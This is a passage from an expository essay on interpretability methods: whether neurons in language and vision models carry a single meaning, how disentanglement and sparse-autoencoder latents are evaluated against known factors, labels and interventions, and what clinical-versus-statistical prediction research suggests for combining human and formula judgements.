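where g and u are learned weights. The function SiLU is close to zero for negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of u · x decides the sign of the activation. In GPT-2 XL the activation can't fall below about −0.17, so its neurons have practically one pole each.

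If 90% of poles respond mainly to one concept and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles do so in only 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the positive pole might respond to sailing and the negative pole to tax law. The share of neurons with one meaning could therefore be far below 90%, although this does not matter to anyone who monitors the sign of the activation as well as its size.

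Of the remaining poles in Cammarata's estimate, about 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% are not yet understood by anyone. He acknowledges that these figures depend heavily on choices such as how far down the range of activations to look and whether to group closely related idioms in two languages. At weaker activations, for example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats and people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. In small sets that he examined more closely, and counting only strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97%. He would rather have given no single number, but early reviewers of the essay felt unanchored without one.

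The Titanic neuron also shows how a second look can raise the count of interpretable neurons. An automated tool had listed jobs for it that seemed unrelated to the ship. In many of them, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata says that a closer look at such "unrelated jobs" almost always ends this way. That may well be true, but if researchers re-examine only the neurons that look mixed, they will correct just the errors that lower the count, which biases it upward.

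### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example in the dispute comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and four co-authors, was mostly optimistic about neurons and reported that even some neurons that had seemed inscrutable turned out to make sense. But it presented one neuron, 4e:55, as a mixture of unrelated things because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

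Cammarata had seen its grid of images hundreds of times. While working on the new essay, he opened the grid again, asked himself what one thing it might show, and saw a V shape. He told MIT Technology Review that this took about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

The speed of the recognition is poor evidence that it was right, because Armstrong and Soelberg also found their nine random factors easy to name. The V shape is better supported by the neuron's responses to images that contain neither cats nor cars. The neuron fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames to the list. Someone who thought of the neuron as "cats and cars" would not have expected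 these responses. They are strongest as evidence if Cammarata chose the images before he knew how the neuron responded to them. If he found them among images that already activated it, the new name was partly made to fit them.

A simple model separates the possible readings. Let V be 1 if an image has a prominent V-shaped outline and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if it shows a cat or a car. Then

activation = α + βV + γC

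On the 2020 reading, β is zero and γ is positive, whereas for a pure V detector, β is positive and γ is zero. Pool tables and bullet trains show that β is positive, but showing that γ is zero requires images of cats and cars without the V, such as a cat curled up asleep or a car seen from the side.

This matters because the essay was revised on 30 October. Head Topics reports that, in the revised account, the neuron still detects cats and cars, and the V shape is the feature they share. This account is compatible with a positive γ, and it is also harder to refute, because a sleeping cat that activates the neuron would have counted against a pure V detector but may not count against the revised account.

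The word "V" also needs a precise definition. The neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face, which some people would call pointed. In a fair test, people who had not seen the activations would rate how V-shaped each image is, or the researcher would use drawn outlines with controlled angles.

Cammarata also reinterprets another example from *Zoom In*, a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah had taken this for superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of neurons from which later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination. This is a better argument than relabelling a grid of images, because it concerns the claim about the neurons' role in the network and anyone with the network's weights can check it. However, it removes only one example of superposition and can't show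 that superposition is absent elsewhere.

He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. In versions he retrained with later architectural improvements, but with the same model size and training data, he judges 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. The difference is too large to be explained by small changes in his standard, but he knew which network he was judging.

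### What counts as one meaning

Cammarata writes, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that "polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron." When a reader sees no theme, the tools or the explanation may be bad, the network may have learned badly, or the neuron may have grown in several related directions. Superposition is only one other possibility. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random characters. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

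This is a good example because the unifying property is narrow. Encoded strings picked at random would rarely all decode to words with the same two letters. But the theme a reader finds also depends on the reader, and a broad theme can cover almost anything. In the BERT study, at least one of two annotators saw a pattern in each of the 33 lists from random directions.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's criterion for a neuron having a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

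In one example of what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, a neuron began in training as a detector of "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last members of such a chain can have nothing in common, and with enough links a chain can join almost any two concepts. The history explains why these things share a neuron, which is what interests Cammarata most, but someone who uses the neuron to detect home-repair advice will still get false alarms from words containing "iy". A criterion that allows offshoots therefore needs a limit on how far they may lie from the neuron's main job, and the right limit may differ between someone studying how networks learn and someone building a monitor.

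Nanda also doubts that researchers could guarantee a complete picture, even if every neuron's name were right. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron, such as one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to inspect one by one.

### Tests of the descriptions

In November, Goodfire published a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its components on each token. Their claim is more modest than the essay's title. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that a neuron's important activations serve only a few functions, which they call modes. They group activations into modes by tracing which earlier neurons drive them and which later ones use the result. Most neurons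 have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for "tornado".

The study also gives a reason to focus on strong activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass through the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This result supports Cammarata's choice of threshold better than reading examples could, at least for the model's average performance. But a small average effect can hide large effects on rare inputs, which may be the inputs a safety monitor is meant to catch.

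AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on each neuron, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 had only a sample of passages. Tigges and colleagues then put the descriptions to three uses:

- A judge model predicted from the description whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- When the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, the model regained 73% of the performance that the method could restore. This applies to strong activations.
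- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second result is relevant to both the role claim and the prediction claim, because it measures what the model does with the simulated values. The third shows that a description contains something the neuron responds to, but a neuron with two functions could pass this test because of either one.

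Random text makes the test easy because it rarely contains near misses. An accuracy of 95% may also be too low for monitoring. Suppose that a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and that the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct.

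testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents lie behind Goodfire's results. The post proposes harder material, including nonsense, jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards), and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a useful baseline: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

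### Counting by output

Two researchers at Anthropic approached the question from the other end. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as at what makes it fire. A neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector w and adds the result to the running total that the model's layers share:

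contribution = a(x) w

A neuron adds some amount of its output vector w when its activation is positive, and some amount of −w when its activation is negative. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

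One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B can seem more or less interpretable depending on whether one examines its inputs or its output. It is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel, so a reader of those inputs would probably call it polysemantic. In both cases, however, it contributes the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John".

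Both findings favour neurons, but the 1% therefore does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because he counted poles and they counted occasions on which a neuron contributes something. A rate of 1% could mean that one neuron in a hundred always mixes two concepts, or that every neuron does so on one occasion in a hundred. A neuron that responds to several unrelated subjects also passes their test if it adds one concept on each occasion.

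There is some evidence that neurons read in this way are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers selected neurons by their inputs and outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### A blind test with a fixed criterion

Other researchers have scored random samples of neurons under rules fixed in advance, with less favourable results. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons from its top-activating passages, then used the description to sort 20 new passages into active and silent ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and neurons in a model designed to keep few of them active averaged 0.866. That was 43% better than neurons in an ordinary model of equal predictive performance, which implies an average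 of about 0.61 for the ordinary neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had a model rate, from 1 to 4, how clearly the images generated for each of 100 neurons in a vision network shared a concept. The neurons averaged 2.24, and SAE latents scored substantially higher.

Neither result refutes Cammarata, because both rely on the kind of single automated pass that he blames for the low figures of 2023. *Sparse Transformer* contains the same disagreement on a small scale. Its researchers read 20 random neurons of the sparse model themselves and found a specific concept in every one.

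A test that both sides could accept would have to fix the criterion before anyone saw the neurons, and still allow the explainer good tools:

1. Researchers draw neurons at random from GPT-2 XL and a recent model, and treat each pole as a separate unit. They add random directions from the same layers, and neurons from a copy of each network with randomised weights.
2. They publish the text collections, the weakest activation that will count, and the maximum length of a description. An offshoot counts as part of the main job only if the description covers it.
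3. People or AI agents study each unit for a fixed time, with whatever experiments they like, and write one description. They do not know which units are controls.
4. Other people, who have not seen the units, use the descriptions to predict activity on new passages. These include strong and weak activations, and near misses written by somebody trying to prove the description wrong.
5. A unit passes if the predictions reach an accuracy set in advance. The researchers report the pass rate for every type of unit, and how often a second description of the same unit gives the same verdict.

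Testing descriptions on near misses would settle the dispute about looseness. Describing the "diy" neuron as "do-it-yourself projects" would fail on unrelated words containing "iy", but a description that listed all three stages might pass. Readers could then see how many neurons need a list and how long the lists are.

The controls are needed to turn a pass rate into an estimate. Let π be the true share of units with one meaning, s the probability that such a unit passes, and f the probability that any other unit passes. The observed pass rate is q = πs + (1 − π)f, so

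π = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the pass rate is 70% and s is 0.95. If f is 0.10, meaning that 10% of the other units pass, then π is 0.71 and the audit's figure is about right. If f is 0.60, π is 0.29. The pass rate of random directions is a rough estimate of f, probably somewhat too high because a few of them will line up with real concepts. A sample of 500 neurons and 500 random directions would be large enough to measure the difference between pass rates of 70% and 60% to within about six percentage points.

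## Checks against known factors, annotated concepts and interventions

The dispute about neurons is hard to settle partly because there is no reference for what a neuron in GPT-2 XL is supposed to respond to. Some tests, though, check interpretations against something independent of readers' judgements and scores. Researchers can generate images from factors they chose themselves, use labels people had already attached to the data, or change a latent's value and see whether the output changes as the latent's name implies.

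### Images built from known factors

The dSprites dataset has 737,280 small black-and-white images, one for each combination of five factors: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Researchers use it to test variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a few latents and rebuild the image from them. The latents are disentangled if each one varies with only one factor. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) tried to achieve this in *β-VAE* by strengthening the part of VAE training that pushes latents towards independence. The number β sets the strength, and β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE.

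People usually judge such a model by a latent traversal. They encode an image, change one latent in steps while keeping the others fixed, and look at the reconstructed images. With a disentangled latent, a shape in the image might move from left to right and otherwise stay the same. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, consider traversals useful for noticing that a model has failed but unreliable for comparing methods. A fair comparison would require someone to look at many traversals for different images, random seeds and stages of training.

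The β-VAE metric replaces the viewer with a classifier:

1. Pick one factor, such as size.
2. Generate a pair of images that have the same size but differ at random in everything else.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between them on each latent.
4. Repeat this for many pairs and average the differences, which gives one list of numbers with an entry for each latent.
5. Produce many such lists for every factor, and train a linear classifier to tell from a list which factor the pairs shared.
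6. Report the classifier's accuracy on new lists.

If one latent tracks only size, its entry is zero whenever the two items in each pair are the same size, so the classifier only has to locate that zero.

### Near-perfect scores and two good latents

Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, repeated the original experiments. Higgins and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy on dSprites, but they left out shape as a factor and discarded the worst half of their training runs. With a similar network and β = 4, Fil and colleagues got a median of 95% without shape and 77% with it. A convolutional network, which is better suited to images, often reached almost 100% without shape and about 90% with it.

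They then looked at traversals from three models, including one from the original paper. All three had nearly perfect scores, but generally only two of the five latents looked well learned, and even those might have been entangled. They describe no rubric or independent raters for this judgement, so "two of five" is a rough count. Kim and Mnih had already found a similar case, a β-VAE that scored 100% with shape excluded, although its latents captured only size and the two positions and ignored rotation completely.

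A short calculation shows how that model got a perfect score. Suppose that m of the K factors each have a latent of their own, and that the latents carry no information about the rest. The classifier recognises those m factors by their zeros. When it finds no zero, it knows that the pairs share one of the other K − m factors, and it guesses among them. Its expected accuracy is

m/K + [(K − m)/K] × [1/(K − m)] = (m + 1)/K

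With four factors, three good latents are enough to score 100%, but two would score only 75%. If a model with two good latents scores close to 100%, its latents must contain some information about the remaining factors.

The classifier can identify the shared factor from small differences between latents. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) constructed three latents that each copy one factor half the time and a different factor the other half, so nobody could give any of them a stable name. But when the pairs share a factor, the two latents that sometimes copy it differ slightly less within each pair, on average, than the third does. If the factors are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the average differences are about 0.25 and 0.33. Averaging over 128 pairs makes this gap easy to detect, and the classifier was right 99.67% of the time.

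The score and the visual judgement can both be correct because they test different things. The metric tests whether the latents together contain enough information to identify the shared factor, while a viewer judges whether changing one latent changes one visible property. The viewer's test is closer to the claim made when a latent is named. In *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019), a metric that varies one factor and holds the rest fixed agreed better with visual judgement than one that holds a single factor fixed.

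The β-VAE metric also needs a baseline. In tests by Fil and colleagues without the shape factor, principal component analysis, which can only compute weighted sums of pixels, averaged 89%. The β-VAE with β = 4 had the same average but a higher median.

### Disagreement among the metrics

Kim and Mnih proposed a metric that does not reward a model for ignoring one factor. It finds the latent that varies least when a factor is held fixed, after adjusting for each latent's usual spread, and links latents to factors by majority vote, so the classifier can no longer combine several latents. But Sepliarskaia and colleagues found three badly entangled latents that score a perfect 1 on this metric. The first gets 38% of its variance from factor 1, 38% from factor 3 and 24% from factor 2. The metric still links it to factor 1 because it varies less than the other two latents when that factor is fixed.

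Another common metric, the mutual information gap, measures how much more informative the best latent is about a factor than the second best. Sepliarskaia and colleagues found no such counterexamples to it. However, it tests only whether each factor is confined to one latent, so a polysemantic latent that holds both the length and the width of a rectangle can pass.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested how much the choice of metric matters in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets and scored them on six metrics. Five of the metrics tended to rank models similarly, though the agreement was strong on some datasets and mild on others. They then used one metric to choose the best training settings, retrained with a new random seed, and checked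 how often the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model.

| | Judged on the same images | Judged on other images |
|---|---|---|
| **By the same metric** | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| **By another metric** | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Most of the advantage over a random choice, which would succeed about half the time, disappeared when either the metric or the images changed. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example from 3D Shapes, a set of coloured scenes, where one type of VAE came first on two metrics and the β-VAE came first on two others.

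Locatello and colleagues also proved that it is impossible to tell from unlabelled data alone which latents are disentangled. For any model with independent latents, another model produces exactly the same images, but each of its latents depends on all the original ones. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis, where many sets of factors fit the data equally well. Finding the intended factors therefore requires either labels or further assumptions about the model and the data.

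### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, measured whether people can use a model's latents. Participants saw two images produced by the model, with a slider for each latent of the first. They moved the sliders to make the first image match the second. The image changed immediately, and a percentage on the screen showed how close the match was. On the artificial data, a 90% match counted as success, and participants could skip an image after 30 seconds.

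The researchers needed models whose relative interpretability they already knew, including one that used the true factors as its latents and an ordinary autoencoder, which has nothing to encourage disentanglement. They tested both on dSprites and on curves that combine a straight line with a wave, using five latents each time. For comparison, other participants did a viewing task, in which they saw examples of a latent at low, medium and high values and decided which group a new example belonged to. Fifteen online workers did each task on each dataset.

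| Success rate | Ordinary autoencoder | True factors |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding, dSprites | 15% | 75% |
| Rebuilding, curves | 34% | 83% |
| Viewing, dSprites | 61% | 75% |
| Viewing, curves | 81% | 65% |

The rebuilding task clearly separated the models on both datasets, but the viewing task did not, and it favoured the entangled model on the curves. Participants who thought aloud said they matched pictures by resemblance without working out what the latent meant. Matching was easy with the autoencoder because its high and low examples of curves had little variety. It was sometimes nearly impossible with the true factors, because a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as an unshifted one.

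Rebuilding is harder to do by resemblance alone because participants have to choose a slider and a direction. Participants who understood the latents often knew both in advance, while the others moved the sliders one by one and watched the percentage. This sometimes worked, so a single success does not prove understanding. The task also exposes interactions between latents, which a traversal of one latent at a time can miss. Because a slider sets a latent's value in the working model, the task gives some evidence for the role claim as well as the naming claim.

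Once researchers trust the method, they can use it without known factors. On handwritten digits, participants rebuilt 73% of images with a model trained to keep the digit's identity in a separate latent, and 38% with an ordinary autoencoder. With ten or eleven controls instead of five or six, the figures were 71% and 35%. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers excluded participants who rebuilt no images. They kept 88% of participants for the better model but only 42% for the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's average leaves out many of the people who could not use it.

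The task relies on the percentage on the screen matching what people see, but eight of ten participants in the laboratory sessions complained that it did not always match. The task also evaluates a set of latents together. Ross and colleagues warn that many tens or hundreds of sliders could overwhelm a person, and an SAE for a language model would need far more.

### Matching latents to annotated concepts

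Photographs have no known generating factors, but people have labelled large collections of them. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, such as wing colour, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled types of object. They trained SAEs on the activations of two image models and looked for latents that are active on exactly the images with a given label.

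They measure the match by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the latent's active images that have the label) with recall R (the share of labelled images on which it is active):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Because an SAE may split one concept over several latents, the method can combine up to three. It picks the best latent, then looks for another that covers the labelled images the first one missed. Suppose 20 images have the label. Latent A is active on 12 of them and on no other images, so its F1 is 0.75. Latent B is active on six of the other eight and on two images without the label. Together they are active on 20 images, 18 of them correct, and F1 rises to 0.90.

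The method counts a pair of latents as active if either one is, which limits what it can recover. Klotz and colleagues mention that "striped belly" might be split into a latent for stripes and one for bellies. The pair would then also be active for striped wings and plain bellies, so the method could not recover the original concept.

A larger SAE has more latents to choose from, so more matches occur by chance. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

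Even a good match may be a coincidence of the collection, as when a latent for water matches the label "webbed feet". To check for this, the researchers had an image editor change one attribute of a photographed bird, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. They made 2,933 such pairs, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which the editor had removed one type of object. Their score for a set of pairs is

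score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Here Δ(added) is the average change in whether the latents matched to the new attribute are active, and Δ(removed) is the same for the old attribute. If the latents for "spotted" always switch on and those for "solid" always switch off, the score is 1 − (−1), or 2. For scenes, where the editor only removes things, the maximum is 1. An untrained SAE scored close to zero, but one published measure of monosemanticity hardly distinguished it from trained SAEs.

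### The effect of dictionary size

Klotz and colleagues varied the number of latents (the dictionary size) from 128 to 4,096. With TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, the match improved with size and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents for all four SAE designs. Beyond that, the response to edits declined for three designs but kept improving up to 2,048 latents for the fourth, which learns nested groups of latents. The researchers interpret the decline as a loss of interpretability and recommend moderate sizes.

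Another possible cause is that each attribute was matched to only three latents. If a larger SAE divides "spotted breast" among six latents, an edited bird may activate one outside the match, and that response will not count towards the score. When the team allowed up to 20 latents per attribute in one SAE, half of the attributes used five or fewer, and many of the others used more. The edited photographs also differ somewhat from real ones. The team's own bird-attribute classifier did worse on them, with an F1 of 0.42 compared with 0.58 on the originals, and narrowly specialised latents may be equally sensitive to such differences.

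The result still shows that an SAE can match labels better without responding better to edits. Across the SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated on birds, but on scenes the correlation was near zero or negative, depending on how the researchers matched the latents. This may help explain why Paulo and colleagues and Puri and colleagues, who also used different measures, disagreed about larger SAEs.

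### Whose list of concepts

All tests that use factors or labels assume that people have listed the right concepts. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that length and width describe a rectangle completely, but so do width and diagonal. A latent that tracks the diagonal perfectly would count as entangled under the first list and disentangled under the second, even though it is equally readable in both cases.

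Scores can depend heavily on the list of factors. On dSprites, adding shape to the list lowered the median score of the β-VAEs from 95% to 77%. For photographs, the list is much less certain, because annotators label what they notice and what the project needs. A latent for motion blur or a photographer's watermark would match none of the 312 bird attributes, even if anyone could name it after looking at its top examples for a minute. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot match a concept missing from the annotations, and suspect some of their unmatched latents represent low-level properties or backgrounds.

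A good match is therefore stronger evidence for interpretability than a poor match is against it. If a latent is active on images with spotted breasts and becomes active when an editor adds spots, the name "spotted breast" has passed a test of the prediction claim. If nothing on the list matches, the latent may be meaningless, or the list may be incomplete.

### Swapping a neuron's value

Editing an image changes the latent's input, so it cannot show whether the model uses the latent. Besides testing when neurons are active, Huang and colleagues tested the claim about their role in GPT-2 XL by copying activations from one run of the model into another. For a neuron with the explanation "years", they record its activation while the model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. They then run "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron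 carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

The researchers did this for groups of neurons as well as single ones, on tasks about numbers, verb tenses, dates and capital cities. They chose some groups by the simulation scores of explanations that named the concept, some by how closely the neurons' activity tracked the concept's words in the test prompts, and some at random. Groups chosen by their explanations did about as well as random groups on every task except numbers, where they did better. Groups whose activity tracked the concept did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

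Much of the failure probably came from wrong explanations rather than from correctly explained neurons that had no effect. The team's tests on 300 neurons had already shown that the explanations predicted activation poorly, and their F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. (All 300 simulation scores were at least 0.8, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.) Neurons that really tracked a concept did influence the answers, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers chose those neurons using the test prompts themselves.

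Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, and even their small groups contained hundreds of neurons. Like other interventions, a swap can miss a neuron's role if the model also stores the same information elsewhere. The test also assumes that the task depends on the concept as the explanation states it. A neuron for "years" might help the model to recognise dates without helping it to add one to a year.

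### Performance on practical tasks

Researchers can also test whether an SAE helps with tasks unrelated to interpretability. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of eight evaluations, run on more than 200 SAEs. The suite includes an autointerpretability score alongside tests such as removing a misleading correlation from a classifier and making a model forget a subject. Another test looks for absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers, much as the Arabic-script latent failed on the prefix "al-". No SAE was best on every test, and Karvonen and colleagues decided against a single overall score because it would hide these trade-offs. A high autointerpretability score therefore cannot replace the other tests.

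The most direct comparison uses probes. A linear probe is a classifier that detects a property, such as whether a text is grammatical, from a weighted sum of all of a layer's activations. A sparse SAE probe uses only a few latents. If those latents correspond to the right concepts, the sparse probe should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two on a wide range of datasets. According to a summary by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, SAE probes rarely outperformed linear probes, and did so mainly when many training labels were wrong and possibly when there was little data. SAE probes did better on simple properties for which the SAE had one highly relevant latent.

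Smith and colleagues ran a similar test themselves. They trained probes to recognise prompts with harmful intent, then tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks. The linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999, meaning it nearly always ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Probes on a single latent did worse. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on data like their training data but lost more accuracy on the new data than the linear probe did. The team had expected them to lose less.

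Reading the latents also exposed a flaw in the training data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless training prompts included questions. They corrected the data before the comparison, which helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws, such as reading the texts on which a linear probe gives its highest values.

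### Whether the task or the latents failed

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that these experiments do not test whether SAE latents are good. He argued that even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better to new data, because harmful intent might depend on dozens of them. The experiments would then be evidence against the idea that simple classifiers generalise better, and perhaps against the usefulness of interpretability for this kind of task, but not against the latents in particular.

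The team replied that a large gap still suggests the SAE missed the right concept, and that a method justified by its usefulness ought to help with a task people care about. They also said they had become more pessimistic because of several disappointing results combined, including those from attempts to make models forget things. But they admit in their report that they are much less sure than before that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data.

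That doubt limits how much we can conclude from one failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a good SAE would win such a comparison 30% of the time and a bad one 10%. A loss would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and would lower a researcher's confidence that the SAE is good from 50% to 44%. Three independent losses would lower it to 32%. But if a plain classifier did well on all three tasks for the same reason, the losses would be little more evidence than a single loss.

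Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use what they understand about the latents. In earlier work, he and his co-authors took a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They examined the latents it used and removed those that seemed to be about gender, which reduced the bias without any data labelled to separate gender from profession. People who misnamed latents in such a test would remove the wrong ones. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task is therefore easier than he had thought, and says he is now less confident that the method would work on a harder one.

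## Ways to combine human judgement with scores

In Marks's test on biographies, people decided which latents were about gender, and a classifier computed its predictions from the rest. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for most of a century, mainly in making predictions about people, and found that experts are much better at some parts of the work than at others.

### Experts against formulas

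In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to make a forecast. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the information, while in statistical prediction a fixed formula combines it. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly they were selected. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula did about as well as the expert or better in all but one.

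One of these studies followed 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors had the same two numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. The clerk's forecasts correlated with first-term grades at 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, and the counsellors' forecasts at 0.35 and 0.69. The differences were not significant, but the counsellors got no measurable benefit from their extra information.

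*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) extended the comparison between experts and formulas to 136 studies. In a later preface to his book, Meehl reports that the expert was more accurate in at most 5% of these studies. The formulas' advantage did not depend on the task, the type of judge or the judge's experience. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when their information included a clinical interview.

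In another study in Meehl's book, fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students. Counsellors who knew a formula's forecast tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, although the difference was only borderline significant. The weaker counsellors, however, did as well as the better ones once they could use the formula. Seeing a latent's score before judging the latent may therefore help a poor rater, but a rater who has seen the score can no longer provide an independent check on it.

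### Rating the parts and adding them up

A 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn helps to explain these results. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated several features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the overall ratings had practically no correlation with survival time, but that the ratings of separate features predicted it when a regression formula combined them.

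Meehl describes a similar case in which three skilled judges read the records of initial interviews. A crude index of their ratings on specific factors correlated at 0.62 with later ratings of progress in the sample used to build it, and at 0.52 in a new sample of 47. The judges' overall forecasts had no validity, and the judges did not agree with each other.

Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to look for and at rating it, but bad at combining the ratings. A simple formula can combine them instead. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the students, though only 23 students had comparable records. A regression formula for 111 students, using a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college, reached 0.38 on data it had not been fitted to. Putting the three numbers on a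 common scale and adding them gave 0.48.

Equal weights can perform this well because moderate changes in weights often have little effect on the result. If X and Y are unrelated and have the same variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. If X and Y are positively correlated, the two sums agree even more closely. Regression weights also fit chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes recommends at least 15 to 20 observations for each predictor before expecting them to beat equal weights. All this assumes that somebody knows whether each predictor is positively or negatively related to the outcome.

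### Judging latents without a survival time

Einhorn could check the doctors' judgements because every patient had a survival time. For latents, the nearest equivalent is activation on new inputs, which shows whether the prediction claim holds for a particular name. Nothing observed later shows whether a latent is interpretable overall, or whether a theme that readers see in its examples is sensible.

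Dawes considers a similar problem, in which a university may want students who will have fulfilling careers, but nobody can measure that for decades, if at all. He suggests choosing predictors that probably correlate positively with the outcome and weighting them equally.

His example is a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullet the police should use. The police wanted one more likely to stop an attacker, and opponents feared worse injuries. Each side argued for or against particular bullets, which mixed up what a bullet should achieve with what each bullet does. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated these questions. Policymakers named three things that mattered: the chance of stopping someone from shooting back, the chance of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on how much each should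 count, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

People who evaluate latents can divide the work in the same way. Those who will use the latents decide which properties matter, such as how well the weak activations fit the name or how strongly the latent affects the output. Raters who don't know the overall purpose then score each property separately, and a formula chosen beforehand combines the scores. Jermyn's rubric for the blind comparison of latents and neurons worked roughly like this, since its total was a sum of separate items.

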